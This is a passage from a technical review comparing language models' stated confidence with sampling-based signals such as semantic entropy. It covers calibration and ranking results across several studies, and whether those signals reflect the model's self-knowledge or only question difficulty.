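Semantic entropy did best overall. In a repeat of the experiment at a temperature of 1, its AUROC ranged from 0.665 for Mistral-7B to 0.898 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and its ECE ranged from 0.030 to 0.119. Stated confidence was more reliable in larger models, while semantic entropy worked well even in the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B. None of the models had been trained to state their confidence.

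In *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, prompted confidence was usually better calibrated than semantic entropy. The paper tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo2 7B on four free-answer datasets and MMLU. Prompted confidence had a lower ECE in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and its average ECE was 0.287, compared with 0.357 for semantic entropy. On the Brier score, which also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, prompted confidence did better in only nine of the 15.

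Both signals were badly calibrated in these tests, and calibrating with graded answers would help more than switching from one signal to the other. Tan and colleagues also used graded answers to fit a temperature to the models' token probabilities. For Llama on TriviaQA, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of those probabilities from 0.173 to 0.023. The ECE was 0.177 for stated confidence and 0.244 for semantic entropy.

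### Models that reason before they answer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, studied how stated confidence changes as a model reasons for longer. They used DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model that they did not train to state confidence. To control the length of its reasoning, they made it answer when it reached a token limit and added the word "Wait" to keep it going if it tried to stop early.

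The test set had 270 questions, about half of them maths problems and most of the rest factual. For semantic entropy, Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers without reasoning, had GPT-4o-mini group them and graded the most common answer. The ten answers took about 220 tokens, so the fairest comparison is with confidence stated after about 220 tokens of reasoning.

| Questions | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, about 220 tokens of reasoning | Semantic entropy, ten short answers |
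|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.56 (39%) | 0.72 (55%) | 0.88 (37%) |
| Factual | 0.66 (51%) | 0.84 (53%) | 0.89 (47%) |
| Maths | 0.59 (27%) | 0.73 (56%) | 0.86 (25%) |

Each cell gives AUROC, with the accuracy of the graded answers in brackets. Reasoning improved the ranking on factual questions but barely changed accuracy, so better answers can't explain most of that gain. The remaining gap between 0.84 and 0.89 is small, because with roughly 130 factual questions an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.035. On maths, semantic entropy kept a clear lead with equal compute, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close.

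The comparison on maths is less equal than the token counts suggest. A model that must answer a competition problem in about 20 tokens is mostly guessing, and its guesses vary from sample to sample, so semantic entropy mainly has to separate the problems the model can solve immediately from the rest. With reasoning, the model answered 56% of problems correctly instead of 25%, and stated confidence had to identify the remaining errors. A developer would usually prefer the second system on maths, despite its lower AUROC, because more of its answers are right.

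Podolak and Verma describe the improvement as better calibration, but they measure it with AUROC. Their averages suggest that the model remained overconfident. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, it answered 63% of the questions correctly and stated a confidence of about 95% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. If those figures describe the same set of answers, its average confidence was about 89%, which implies an ECE of at least 0.26.

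They considered two explanations of where the stated number comes from. The model might have an internal estimate of its own reliability that it can report directly. They favour the other explanation, self-sampling, in which the model writes down several candidate answers while reasoning, and its stated confidence summarises how strongly the reasoning favours one of them. On this view, a long chain of reasoning compares candidate answers within a single output, as semantic entropy does across ten outputs.

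To test this, Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of that prediction as a confidence score. With 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. With no reasoning to read, the two scores hardly correlated. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible estimate of its uncertainty and must sample to produce one.

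The evidence does not establish this. DeepSeek was instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and a sample response includes remarks such as "My confidence is high". A reader could pick up such remarks without counting alternatives. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to add the correct answer to its list of candidates. If DeepSeek was wrong and had never considered the correct answer, this would add an option and could raise the entropy only for wrong answers. Even then, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57.

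There is also evidence that a model can state a useful confidence without a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, with no reasoning, is above chance. After Steyvers and colleagues trained models on the agreement among their own answers, a number written straight after a short answer ranked answers almost as well as ten samples did. Reasoning is therefore not the only way to improve a stated confidence.

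Müller and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reasoning. Stated confidence was slightly more informative in reasoning models than in instruction-tuned ones, most clearly in OpenAI's gpt-oss models on GPQA and the college-level calculation set SciBench. They found no difference in size or architecture that explained why gpt-oss did better than other reasoning models, and they suspect undisclosed differences in training. Both studies included DeepSeek models, so their results may also differ because of how they asked for confidence. Müller and colleagues asked only after the answer, while Podolak and Verma told the model to think about its confidence throughout.

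A model's reasoning text can also help predict whether its answer is correct, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of "Wait" in this text, then fitted a regression on 40% of the graded questions to predict correctness. On common specialties, the regression had an AUROC of 0.793 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.769 for s1.1-32B, another reasoning model. Semantic entropy did better, with 0.837 and 0.861. The regression had the lower ECE for both models (0.014 and 0.039, compared with 0.051 and 0.065), as expected, since it was fitted to graded answers from the same datasets.

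Longer reasoning usually went with more errors. The fitted weights linked a higher count of "Wait" to errors in DeepSeek but to correct answers in s1.1. For s1.1, the likelihood of the whole output ranked answers as well as the regression did, with an AUROC of 0.773. The regression brought s1.1 only limited improvement on the less common specialties.

### Models trained to state confidence

Few studies have compared stated confidence trained on correctness with repeated sampling. Damani and colleagues, for RLCR, and Fan and colleagues, for CREDO, compared different ways to read confidence from one output, so their results don't show how either method would perform against ten samples.

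*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* compares the written confidence of models trained by RLCR or Rewarding Doubt with the semantic entropy of the original models. Written confidence after RLCR training had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy for all three models tested. After Rewarding Doubt training, it had a higher AUROC for Llama and Mistral and a lower one for Qwen. The trained models' written confidence was better calibrated than semantic entropy in five of the six comparisons, as measured by ECE.

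These results don't show which signal is better for a given trained model. The written confidence and the semantic entropy come from different models, one before training and one after, which give different answers and make different errors. A direct test would compute semantic entropy from the RLCR model's samples and use both signals to rank the same answers. The comparison also appears in a paper that proposes a rival method, so the baselines may have received less tuning than their inventors would have given them.

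The next table lists the main numbers from the three groups. Each cell in the last two columns gives AUROC followed by ECE, with a dash where there is no comparable figure. The sampled score is consistency for Hobelsberger and colleagues, and semantic entropy for the other two groups.

| Kind of model | Study and task | Samples | Stated confidence | Sampled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Hobelsberger and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, SQuAD | 5 | 0.573 / 0.124 | 0.758 / 0.149 (ECE too low) |
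| Prompted | Hobelsberger and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 5 | 0.700 / 0.309 | 0.793 / 0.134 |
| Prompted | Tan and colleagues, average of three models on five datasets | – | – / 0.287 | – / 0.357 |
| Prompted, two of ten reasoning | Testoni and Calixto, average of ten models, medical exams | 10 | – | 0.817 / 0.067 |
| Reasoning, about 220 tokens | Podolak and Verma, DeepSeek-R1-32B, mixed questions | 10 | 0.72 / – | 0.88 / – |
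| Trained, RLCR | *Semantic-level Reward*, Llama, four datasets | – | 0.702 / 0.163 | 0.747 / 0.173 |
| Trained, RLCR | Same, Qwen | – | 0.703 / 0.199 | 0.788 / 0.259 |
| Trained, RLCR | Same, Mistral | – | 0.675 / 0.184 | 0.743 / 0.201 |
| Trained, Rewarding Doubt | Same, Llama | – | 0.777 / 0.197 | 0.747 / 0.173 |
| Trained, Rewarding Doubt | Same, Qwen | – | 0.760 / 0.122 | 0.788 / 0.259 |
| Trained, Rewarding Doubt | Same, Mistral | – | 0.802 / 0.133 | 0.743 / 0.201 |

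Stated and sampled scores can be compared within a row, but differences between rows also reflect the questions, models and grading.

### Why the rankings differ

The number of samples limits how finely agreement can rank answers, as Del and colleagues noted in their study of reasoning models on 17 tasks. The better signal can therefore differ between a study that uses two samples and one that uses ten, even with the same model and questions.

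Temperature matters for the same reason. It changes how much responses vary, which is what answer frequency measures, and Lamb and colleagues' gains from fitting the temperature show how much it can affect a sampled score. Müller and colleagues argue that repeating their experiment at other temperatures would have had little benefit because temperature mainly changes this variation, but that is a reason to test other temperatures when the score is answer frequency. The effect can be small, though. Testoni and Calixto found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 did little to change how the ten models compared, although DeepSeek-R1-70B became less accurate and less well calibrated.

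Agreement between sampled answers is stronger evidence that the model is not just guessing when it answers in free text than when it picks from a few options. Two independent random guesses match half the time on a yes-or-no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but they would rarely match in free text. But free-text answers need a judge to group them, and its mistakes add noise that multiple-choice studies avoid.

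Studies also differ in which answers they grade. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right seven times and gives the same wrong answer three times, then gets the second right four times and gives the same wrong answer six times. These 20 samples can produce three different AUROCs, depending on which answers a study grades.

| Answers graded | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
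| The most common answer to each question | Majority share | 1.00 |
| All 20 answers | Share of samples that agree with the answer being graded | 0.76 |
| All 20 answers | Majority share for the question | 0.65 |

A model that stated 95% every time would have an AUROC of 0.50 in all three cases. Müller and colleagues scored every sampled response by its own frequency, as in the second row. Podolak and Verma graded the most common answer when they tested semantic entropy but a single answer when they tested stated confidence. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' TriviaQA tests, accuracy was about 50% for the answers scored by stated confidence, 51% for those scored by consistency and 61% for those scored by token probability. Part of any difference in AUROC may therefore come from differences in the answers being scored.

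Sampling has an advantage in most of these comparisons because it gets more compute. A prompted confidence takes one or two short outputs, while a sampling-based score usually takes five or ten. Podolak and Verma show that stated confidence on factual questions came close to semantic entropy when both used about 220 tokens. Waiting times can still differ at equal token counts, because ten samples can run in parallel, while a long chain of reasoning must run in sequence.

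The model's strength also affects the result. Testoni and Calixto found that, at the lower temperature, Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC of the ten models for semantic entropy, although it was among the least accurate and worst calibrated. The more accurate models made fewer errors, but their sampled answers largely agreed on some of those errors, which makes them hard to detect. A high AUROC can therefore mean that a model makes many obvious mistakes, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the model is the better one to deploy.

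ECE is even harder to compare across studies, because researchers have to convert entropy into a probability. For example, ten answers split 6/3/1 have an entropy of 0.90. Using $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$ gives a confidence of 0.41. Dividing the entropy by its maximum for ten different answers and subtracting from 1 gives 0.61, while using the maximum for four options gives 0.35. All three conversions rank questions identically, but at most one can be calibrated on a given dataset.

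Testoni and Calixto report an ECE of 0.048 for the semantic entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exams, while Tan and colleagues report 0.409 for the same model and measure on MMLU. The questions differ, but both sets are multiple-choice, and a gap this large probably comes partly from differences in method.

Müller and colleagues show a real case in which a score with no meaningful relation to correctness had a lower (better) ECE than one with a clear relation. Its AUROC was only slightly worse, so they recommend looking at calibration plots alongside both numbers.

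Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated in the training domain than elsewhere. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model was much better calibrated on HotpotQA, its training domain, than on other datasets, although it ranked answers about equally well on both. The averages in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* also include the training domain, so they partly reflect performance on familiar kinds of question. Semantic entropy needs no training questions, but Testoni and Calixto found that it separated right from wrong answers less well on harder types of question, such as those about medical procedures, than on easier types, such as definitions.

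## Whether the signals reflect the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A confidence signal that only identifies generally hard questions can still rank one model's answers well. Researchers can test in three ways whether the signal also contains information about that particular model, such as whether the model has learned a certain fact. They can check whether a predictor built from one model predicts another model's errors just as well. They can compare right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions. And they can examine what a trained signal tracks on unfamiliar topics, where it can't use success rates from its training data.

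### Predicting another model's errors

If a model's confidence used private information about its own reliability, a predictor built from that model should judge its answers better than a predictor built from a different model. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) contradicted Kadavath and colleagues' earlier suggestion that models are best at judging their own answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to classify answers as right or wrong, using about 20,000 graded examples from a mix of benchmarks. They used the classifier's probability as the confidence score, rather than a number written as text. On LLaMA-2 7B's answers, a classifier built from Mistral 7B had a higher AUROC than one built from LLaMA-2 7B. Mistral models often had this advantage on the answers of LLaMA models.

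Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain none of the answering model's internal states. On open-ended MMLU questions, these classifiers did about as well as a probe on the model's own frozen activations, so a probe can reach a respectable AUROC without any self-knowledge. Fine-tuning the whole model for the task worked much better than either.

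Mistral's advantage may come from broader knowledge. A classifier that sees the answer can compare it with its own answer, so a model with more knowledge can better judge any model's answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried to remove this advantage by hiding the answer. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. As the score, they used the probability of the word "yes" when the model was asked whether an answer was right or, with the answer hidden, whether the named model would get the question right.

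When the answer was visible, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on MMLU and Llama scored 78.3%. When the answer was hidden, the two models did about equally well at predicting Llama's correctness. Llama was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen 78.2%.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge of this kind, but the hidden-answer figures are weak evidence for it. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always forecast success would be as accurate as either model. Predictors with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how well they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In another of their comparisons, two predictors of Llama3-70B's correctness had accuracies of 0.798 and 0.822, but AUROCs of 0.584 and 0.849. Llama and Qwen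 could therefore differ in AUROC despite their near-identical accuracies.

The better evidence comes from training one predictor on the graded answers of eight models. The table compares this general predictor with specific predictors, each trained only on the answers of the model it judges. All the predictors are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, and their input includes the answer.

| Model whose answers the predictor judges | AUROC, specific predictor | AUROC, general predictor |
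|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (judging itself) | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better when it was also trained on records from seven other models, and this general predictor worked on two models that were not in its training data. Part of its lead over the predictors trained on a single model probably comes from having eight times as many training examples. But if errors were mostly peculiar to each model, examples from other models should have helped much less.

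Xiao and colleagues then took a version of the general predictor that was given only the question and the chosen option, and removed the answering model's name from its prompt. AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, still above the specific predictor's 0.810. Accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%, so the name helped a little. With the answer hidden, the general predictor's accuracy was 2 points higher than the specific one's. It had no answer to check, so the gain must come from patterns in which questions models tend to get right.

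The model's own history matters in some cases. Zhang and colleagues keep a record of a model's past tasks, with the confidence it stated on each and whether it succeeded. For each new answer, their XCONF method finds the 50 past tasks closest in content and stated confidence and computes the share that succeeded. It then shows the model these cases, asks it to state its confidence again and averages this new confidence with the success share. If 30 of the 50 tasks succeeded and the model now writes 70%, the score is 0.65. The four models tested, which included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no extra training to state confidence. XCONF's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, though the agreement measure did not use graded outcomes.

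Using another model's record of past grades in place of a model's own usually worsened calibration only slightly, but it failed where the two models made different errors. Shared difficulty would produce this pattern, because either record describes both models when they fail on the same questions. Where their errors differ, a model's own record contains information specific to that model, but this information comes from past grades rather than from any ability of the model to inspect itself.

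### Right and wrong answers at equal difficulty

To hold difficulty constant, a researcher can sort questions into groups of similar population difficulty and compute AUROC only from pairs within the same group. If group $g$ contains $n_g^{+}$ right and $n_g^{-}$ wrong answers, the combined score is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_g n_g^{+} n_g^{-}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_g}{\sum_g n_g^{+} n_g^{-}}.$$

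The model in the earlier example answers 45 of 50 easy questions and 15 of 50 hard ones correctly. Suppose one signal is 1 for every easy question and 0 for every hard one. Another is 1 for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, regardless of difficulty.

| Signal | Overall AUROC | AUROC within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Information about the model's own errors | 0.80 | 0.80 |

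The usual measure slightly favours the signal that contains no information about this model. Only the comparison within groups reveals the difference.

The comparison depends on a good measure of difficulty. If the reference group is small, some questions end up in the wrong difficulty group, and a signal that reflects only difficulty can still score above 0.5 within groups. A positive result is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if the reference group is large or varied.

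Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of their classifier's performance came from recognising the kind of question rather than assessing the answer. They describe someone who speaks only English but knows how often her friend Alice makes mistakes in each foreign language. She can guess how likely Alice is to be wrong by recognising the language, without understanding a word. To measure the effect of this kind of recognition, they replaced the answers in the classifier's training data with wrong options and kept the original grades, so it could learn only which questions tended to go with errors.

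It did about as well as the probe on frozen activations, but much worse than the classifier trained on the real answers. Recognising the question therefore explains a good part of the performance. The rest may not reflect self-knowledge, because a classifier can also judge an answer by knowing the correct one, as Mistral may have done with LLaMA's answers.

Another measure of difficulty is how well known the subject of a question is. Famous people and works appear far more often in training data than obscure ones, so a model might state high confidence whenever a question contains a famous name. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions, half about entities with very many Wikipedia page views and half about entities with very few. Eight model configurations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated their confidence in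 writing from 1 to 5, without extra training for this.

Across all the questions, fame and stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.305. This came entirely from the difference between the famous and obscure halves of the set, since models tended to write "5" for famous entities and "3" for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities alone, the correlation was −0.005. But the models' confidence in this half correlated with whether they had known the fact when asked the plain question earlier ($r = 0.134$), so their ratings contained some information about individual facts beyond the entity's fame.

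The effect is small, explaining about 2% of the variation in confidence. If the models knew half of the facts, it would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.58. The effect also varied between models. Claude's confidence followed fame and knowledge of the fact about equally, while that of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely.

The design does not rule out other explanations for this small correlation. Some questions about an obscure person are easier than others, and the person's fame does not capture that difference. For example, a model may be able to guess a person's country from her name, but not who her teacher was. It could then be more confident and more often right about the country without having any particular knowledge of itself. The prompts also included a document giving a wrong answer, and in one condition told the model to rely only on that document, so a rating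 did not always refer to the model's own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, notes that the five-point scale is coarse, which may have weakened the correlation.

The written confidence of Cacioli's retrained Gemma model did not reliably rank answers within groups of questions of similar difficulty. Cacioli measured difficulty by how often Gemma itself answered correctly. This is a stricter control than using other models' accuracy, because it also removes differences in how hard the questions are for Gemma in particular. The result seems to suggest the opposite conclusion, but written confidence could fail this comparison and still reflect gaps specific to the model.

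### What a trained probe follows on unfamiliar topics

A predictor that has learned success rates by topic should be less accurate when the topics change. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested how well trained confidence still works after such a change. They used ten open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, the medical exam set MedMCQA with four, and computer-generated arithmetic with four or ten.

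Each topic appeared in either the training set or the test set, but not both. The MedMCQA training set, for example, included questions on surgery and pharmacology but none on ophthalmology, physiology or skin. The arithmetic test set was much closer to its training set. It contained only multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training set included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction with numbers of the same size.

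Yax and colleagues read the trained confidence from a probe rather than from generated text. They fine-tuned each model together with a linear layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1 before the model answers. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, which they call its accuracy on the question. Because the probe's input doesn't include the model's answer, the probe can't score well by checking that answer. The fine-tuned model outputs only confidence, while the original model still gives the answers.

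They compared the probe's output with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. For a question with $M$ options and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, it is

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. High consistency plays the same role as low semantic entropy, but Yax and colleagues computed consistency exactly from the option probabilities instead of sampling answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

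Before training, the confidence that the models wrote when prompted had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's average correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model and dataset. These two results differ in both the training and the way confidence was read out. The prompted baseline may also be unusually weak, because the instruction-tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format and had only five tokens to write a percentage.

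What the probe had learned depended on the dataset. These are the correlations for one training run of Qwen3.5-9B.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical topics not seen in training | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic close to the training data | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the probe gave high confidence both when the model reliably chose the right option and when it reliably chose a wrong one. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level, although the model's accuracy was lower on many questions.

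This is how a probe should behave if it can tell how concentrated the answer distribution is but not which option is right. Suppose the model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, and the favoured option is correct on 80% of such questions. The probe can't tell these questions from the other 20%, so it minimises squared error by predicting the average accuracy (the probability the model gives the correct option), which is $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.78$. When the model spreads its probability evenly over the four options, the best prediction is 0.25. The best prediction is never lower than this at any level of consistency, as long as the model's favoured options are right more often than chance. Training the probe on accuracy therefore does not teach it to detect consistent errors on new topics.

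The other models showed the same split. In the next table, a positive number means that confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy, and a negative number means that it correlated more strongly with consistency. The last column shows results for a probe placed halfway through the network instead of at the end.

| Training questions | Test questions | Probe at the end | Probe in the middle |
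|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and medical | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or medical | All five sets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

When the questions changed to science and medicine, the confidence of the models trained on arithmetic switched from following accuracy to following consistency. The difference therefore depends on how close the test questions are to the training questions, not on the arithmetic training alone.

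The order of learning fits this account. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, the probe tracked consistency early in training. With more training, it tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but on the test topics it still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. A developer who checked such a probe only on the training questions would wrongly think it could detect consistent errors.

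Yax and colleagues put the probe in the middle of the network because the final layers directly encode the option probabilities, and the probe might have copied them. The middle probe was less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.55, but it still tracked consistency. It almost completely lost the ability to track accuracy on arithmetic. Information about consistency is therefore present well before the output, while the information the probe uses to predict accuracy on familiar questions seems to require the later layers.

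They describe confidence that tracks consistency as first-person metacognition, because the model uses information about its own state. Confidence that tracks accuracy is third-person, because the model learns its success rates on familiar material as an outside observer could. The English speaker with the list of Alice's mistakes is in this position, as is a model trained on average accuracy by category, like GPT-3 in 2022. The arithmetic result has another possible explanation, though. After training on more than 100,000 graded problems, the fine-tuned model may have learned to solve one-digit multiplication better than the original, and could therefore detect when the original's favoured option was wrong.

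The first-person reading also needs more support. Different models are often uncertain about the same questions, so a probe that recognised generally confusing questions would also correlate with its own model's consistency. To rule this out, a researcher could check whether the probe follows its own model's consistency more closely than another model's. In their analysis of individual questions, Yax and colleagues found that confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as questions got further from the training data ($r = 0.49$). But they first averaged accuracy, consistency and confidence over all ten models, which removes most of what is specific to any one model, so their analysis can't settle the issue.

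Trained classifiers that see the answer seem to transfer better. Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no social science, yet their classifier did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor, trained on MMLU, had an AUROC of 0.896 on TriviaQA, against 0.895 for one trained on TriviaQA itself. Its ECE was much worse (0.105 against 0.023), but recalibrating with 5% of the new data reduced it to 0.031. These classifiers can use general knowledge to check an answer, which is useful on any topic, whereas Yax and colleagues' probe had no answer to check and had to predict whether the model would find one.

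Their models were fairly small, ran in a compressed 4-bit form and answered without reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers may have other information to use, such as how many times it changed its answer along the way.

### How much of semantic entropy is difficulty

Bao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.51 between one model's semantic entropy and the error rate of other models on the same questions. This shows that semantic entropy partly reflects difficulty shared across models, because entropy that reflected only gaps in one model's knowledge would be a poor predictor of other models' errors. They also measured this correlation for other signals, including three written confidence reports from models without confidence training. Their data included two sets of competition mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC.

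| Signal | HARP, all | E2H-AMC, all | HARP, answered correctly | E2H-AMC, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Disagreement across seven rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Average token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Stated probability of being right, reversed | 0.386 | 0.293 | – | – |
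| Stated certainty in words, reversed | 0.291 | 0.338 | – | – |
| Stated difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.466 | 0.390 | – | – |

Solution length correlates with problem difficulty about as well as semantic entropy does, although it isn't a measure of confidence. A model writes more on problems that take more steps, and those tend to be the problems that other models get wrong. A signal can therefore correlate with difficulty even if it involves no assessment of the model's own reliability.

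The stated probabilities correlated more weakly with difficulty than semantic entropy did. This doesn't show that they contain more self-knowledge, because noise weakens a signal's correlation with everything. The models also had to give these probabilities without solving the problem, so they are forecasts about the question rather than judgements of an answer. The averages don't all cover the same models either, since those for semantic entropy include four models on each dataset, while the average for stated probabilities on HARP includes five.

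Among questions that a model had answered correctly, Bao and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.40 to 0.48 between semantic entropy and difficulty. They take this as evidence that entropy contains information about difficulty beyond the model's own correctness. But a single correct answer is a rough measure of how reliable a model is on a question. Suppose it gets one question right 95% of the time and another 55%. Both can end up in the correct group, and the second will have higher entropy because the model is less reliable on it. If other models also get the second question wrong more often, entropy will correlate with population difficulty even if it measures only this model's own reliability.

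Among questions the model got wrong, the correlation for semantic entropy was only 0.138 across both datasets. Other models also failed on many of these questions, so difficulty may vary less within this group, which alone would weaken the correlation. Consistent errors would weaken it too, because entropy is low when the model repeats the same wrong answer, however hard the question is.

This analysis holds correctness constant and lets difficulty vary. A test of self-knowledge has to vary correctness while holding difficulty constant, so the results show that semantic entropy reflects difficulty, but not that it reflects only difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer to an algebra problem that most other models solved, but gave the right answer to all seven rewordings of it. The disagreement score was zero, which was accurate as a measure of difficulty but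 useless for catching the error.

The correlation with difficulty may also be stronger than 0.51 suggests, because the difficulty measure is noisy and random error in a measure generally lowers its correlation with any other signal. When Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four in every possible way, the two groups' difficulty rankings had a median correlation of 0.818 on E2H-AMC but only 0.463 on HARP. The models' error rates also correlated only moderately with human-derived difficulty ratings, at 0.354 on HARP and 0.535 on E2H-AMC, so questions that are hard for models are not always hard for people.

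Because these signals overlap with difficulty, they are less useful for choosing which questions to pass to a stronger model. On E2H-AMC, GPT-5.4 was 33 percentage points more accurate than the average of two smaller models on the hardest questions, but 46 points more accurate on the next hardest group. Sending it the most uncertain questions would therefore use much of the budget on questions that it also gets wrong. On the easiest questions, all of which the smaller models got right, GPT-5.4 was 6 points less accurate.

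Bao and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 only the questions on which a weaker model's answers showed moderate agreement across prompts. With Qwen3-8B as the weaker model, this raised accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points over random selection. With Phi-4, it beat the best alternative by 0.7 points when at most 10% of questions could be sent and by 4.4 points when the limit was 20%. Each result comes from 280 test questions, so 0.3 points is about one question.

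### Which results separate self-knowledge from difficulty

Neither stated confidence nor agreement among samples purely reflects a model's knowledge of itself. Semantic entropy correlates with other models' failures, which is the most direct evidence in its case. For trained confidence, the most direct evidence is that other models' graded answers improve a predictor of one model's errors, and that removing the model's name hardly affects the predictor's ranking. The evidence on trained confidence concerns classifiers, and it can't rule out a private signal that their training failed to use.

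The evidence that the signals also reflect something specific to the model, beyond the question's difficulty, is weaker. Among obscure entities, the confidence a model stated when prompted correlated weakly with whether it knew the fact. A method that looks up past grades failed with another model's records where the two models' errors differed. Yax and colleagues' experiment shows that a probe on unfamiliar topics follows how settled the model is on an answer more closely than whether that answer is right, but it doesn't show whether other models are equally settled on the same questions.

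None of these experiments trained a model to write its confidence as text and then compared its right and wrong answers at equal population difficulty. They therefore do not show how much of the AUROC of methods such as RLCR and ConfTuner comes from recognising hard questions.

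## Where stated confidence and sample agreement part ways

Stated confidence and sample agreement can rank a model's answers equally well overall and still disagree about many individual answers. A model may give the same answer every time but state low confidence in it, or it may give different answers and state high confidence in each. What counts as low depends on the confidence the model usually states, so 80% is a sign of doubt if the model writes 95% by default.

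### How closely the two signals move together

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The study used base and instruction-tuned models as released, without training them to state confidence. Each model wrote a confidence score from 0 to 10 next to its answer.

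On eight classification tasks, the internal signal was the probability of the chosen option, and its correlation with the stated score across individual questions averaged only 0.135. On two free-answer tasks, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and compared the average stated score with the negative of semantic entropy. The table summarises their correlations for ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models.

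| Task | Base models, mean (range) | Instruction-tuned models, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.194 (−0.034 to 0.355) | 0.405 (0.153 to 0.591) |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | −0.027 (−0.148 to 0.056) | 0.080 (−0.017 to 0.245) |

The prompts may have weakened these correlations. They included example answers with random confidence scores, which could have taught the models that the score is unrelated to the answer. The entropy formula also used the raw probability of each text, so longer answers looked less certain.

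Zhang and colleagues link much of the mismatch to stated scores that cluster near the top of the scale, where they can't reflect differences between questions. In a test on three models, adding praise for earlier answers to the prompt raised the average stated score from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut its correlation with option probability from 0.266 to 0.130. Criticism and irrelevant sentences also raised the score and weakened the correlation.

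In another test, on Qwen2.5-14B, higher entropy went with higher stated confidence in 11 of 16 settings. This is little evidence that the two measures conflict, because the test averaged the model's stated confidence across all the answer options. If the confidences in four options add up to 100%, their average is 25% whatever the entropy.

*MetaFaith* (2025) found that how decisively models phrase their answers correlates only weakly with their underlying confidence. Such weak correlations mean that the two signals often disagree, but they don't show which one is right.

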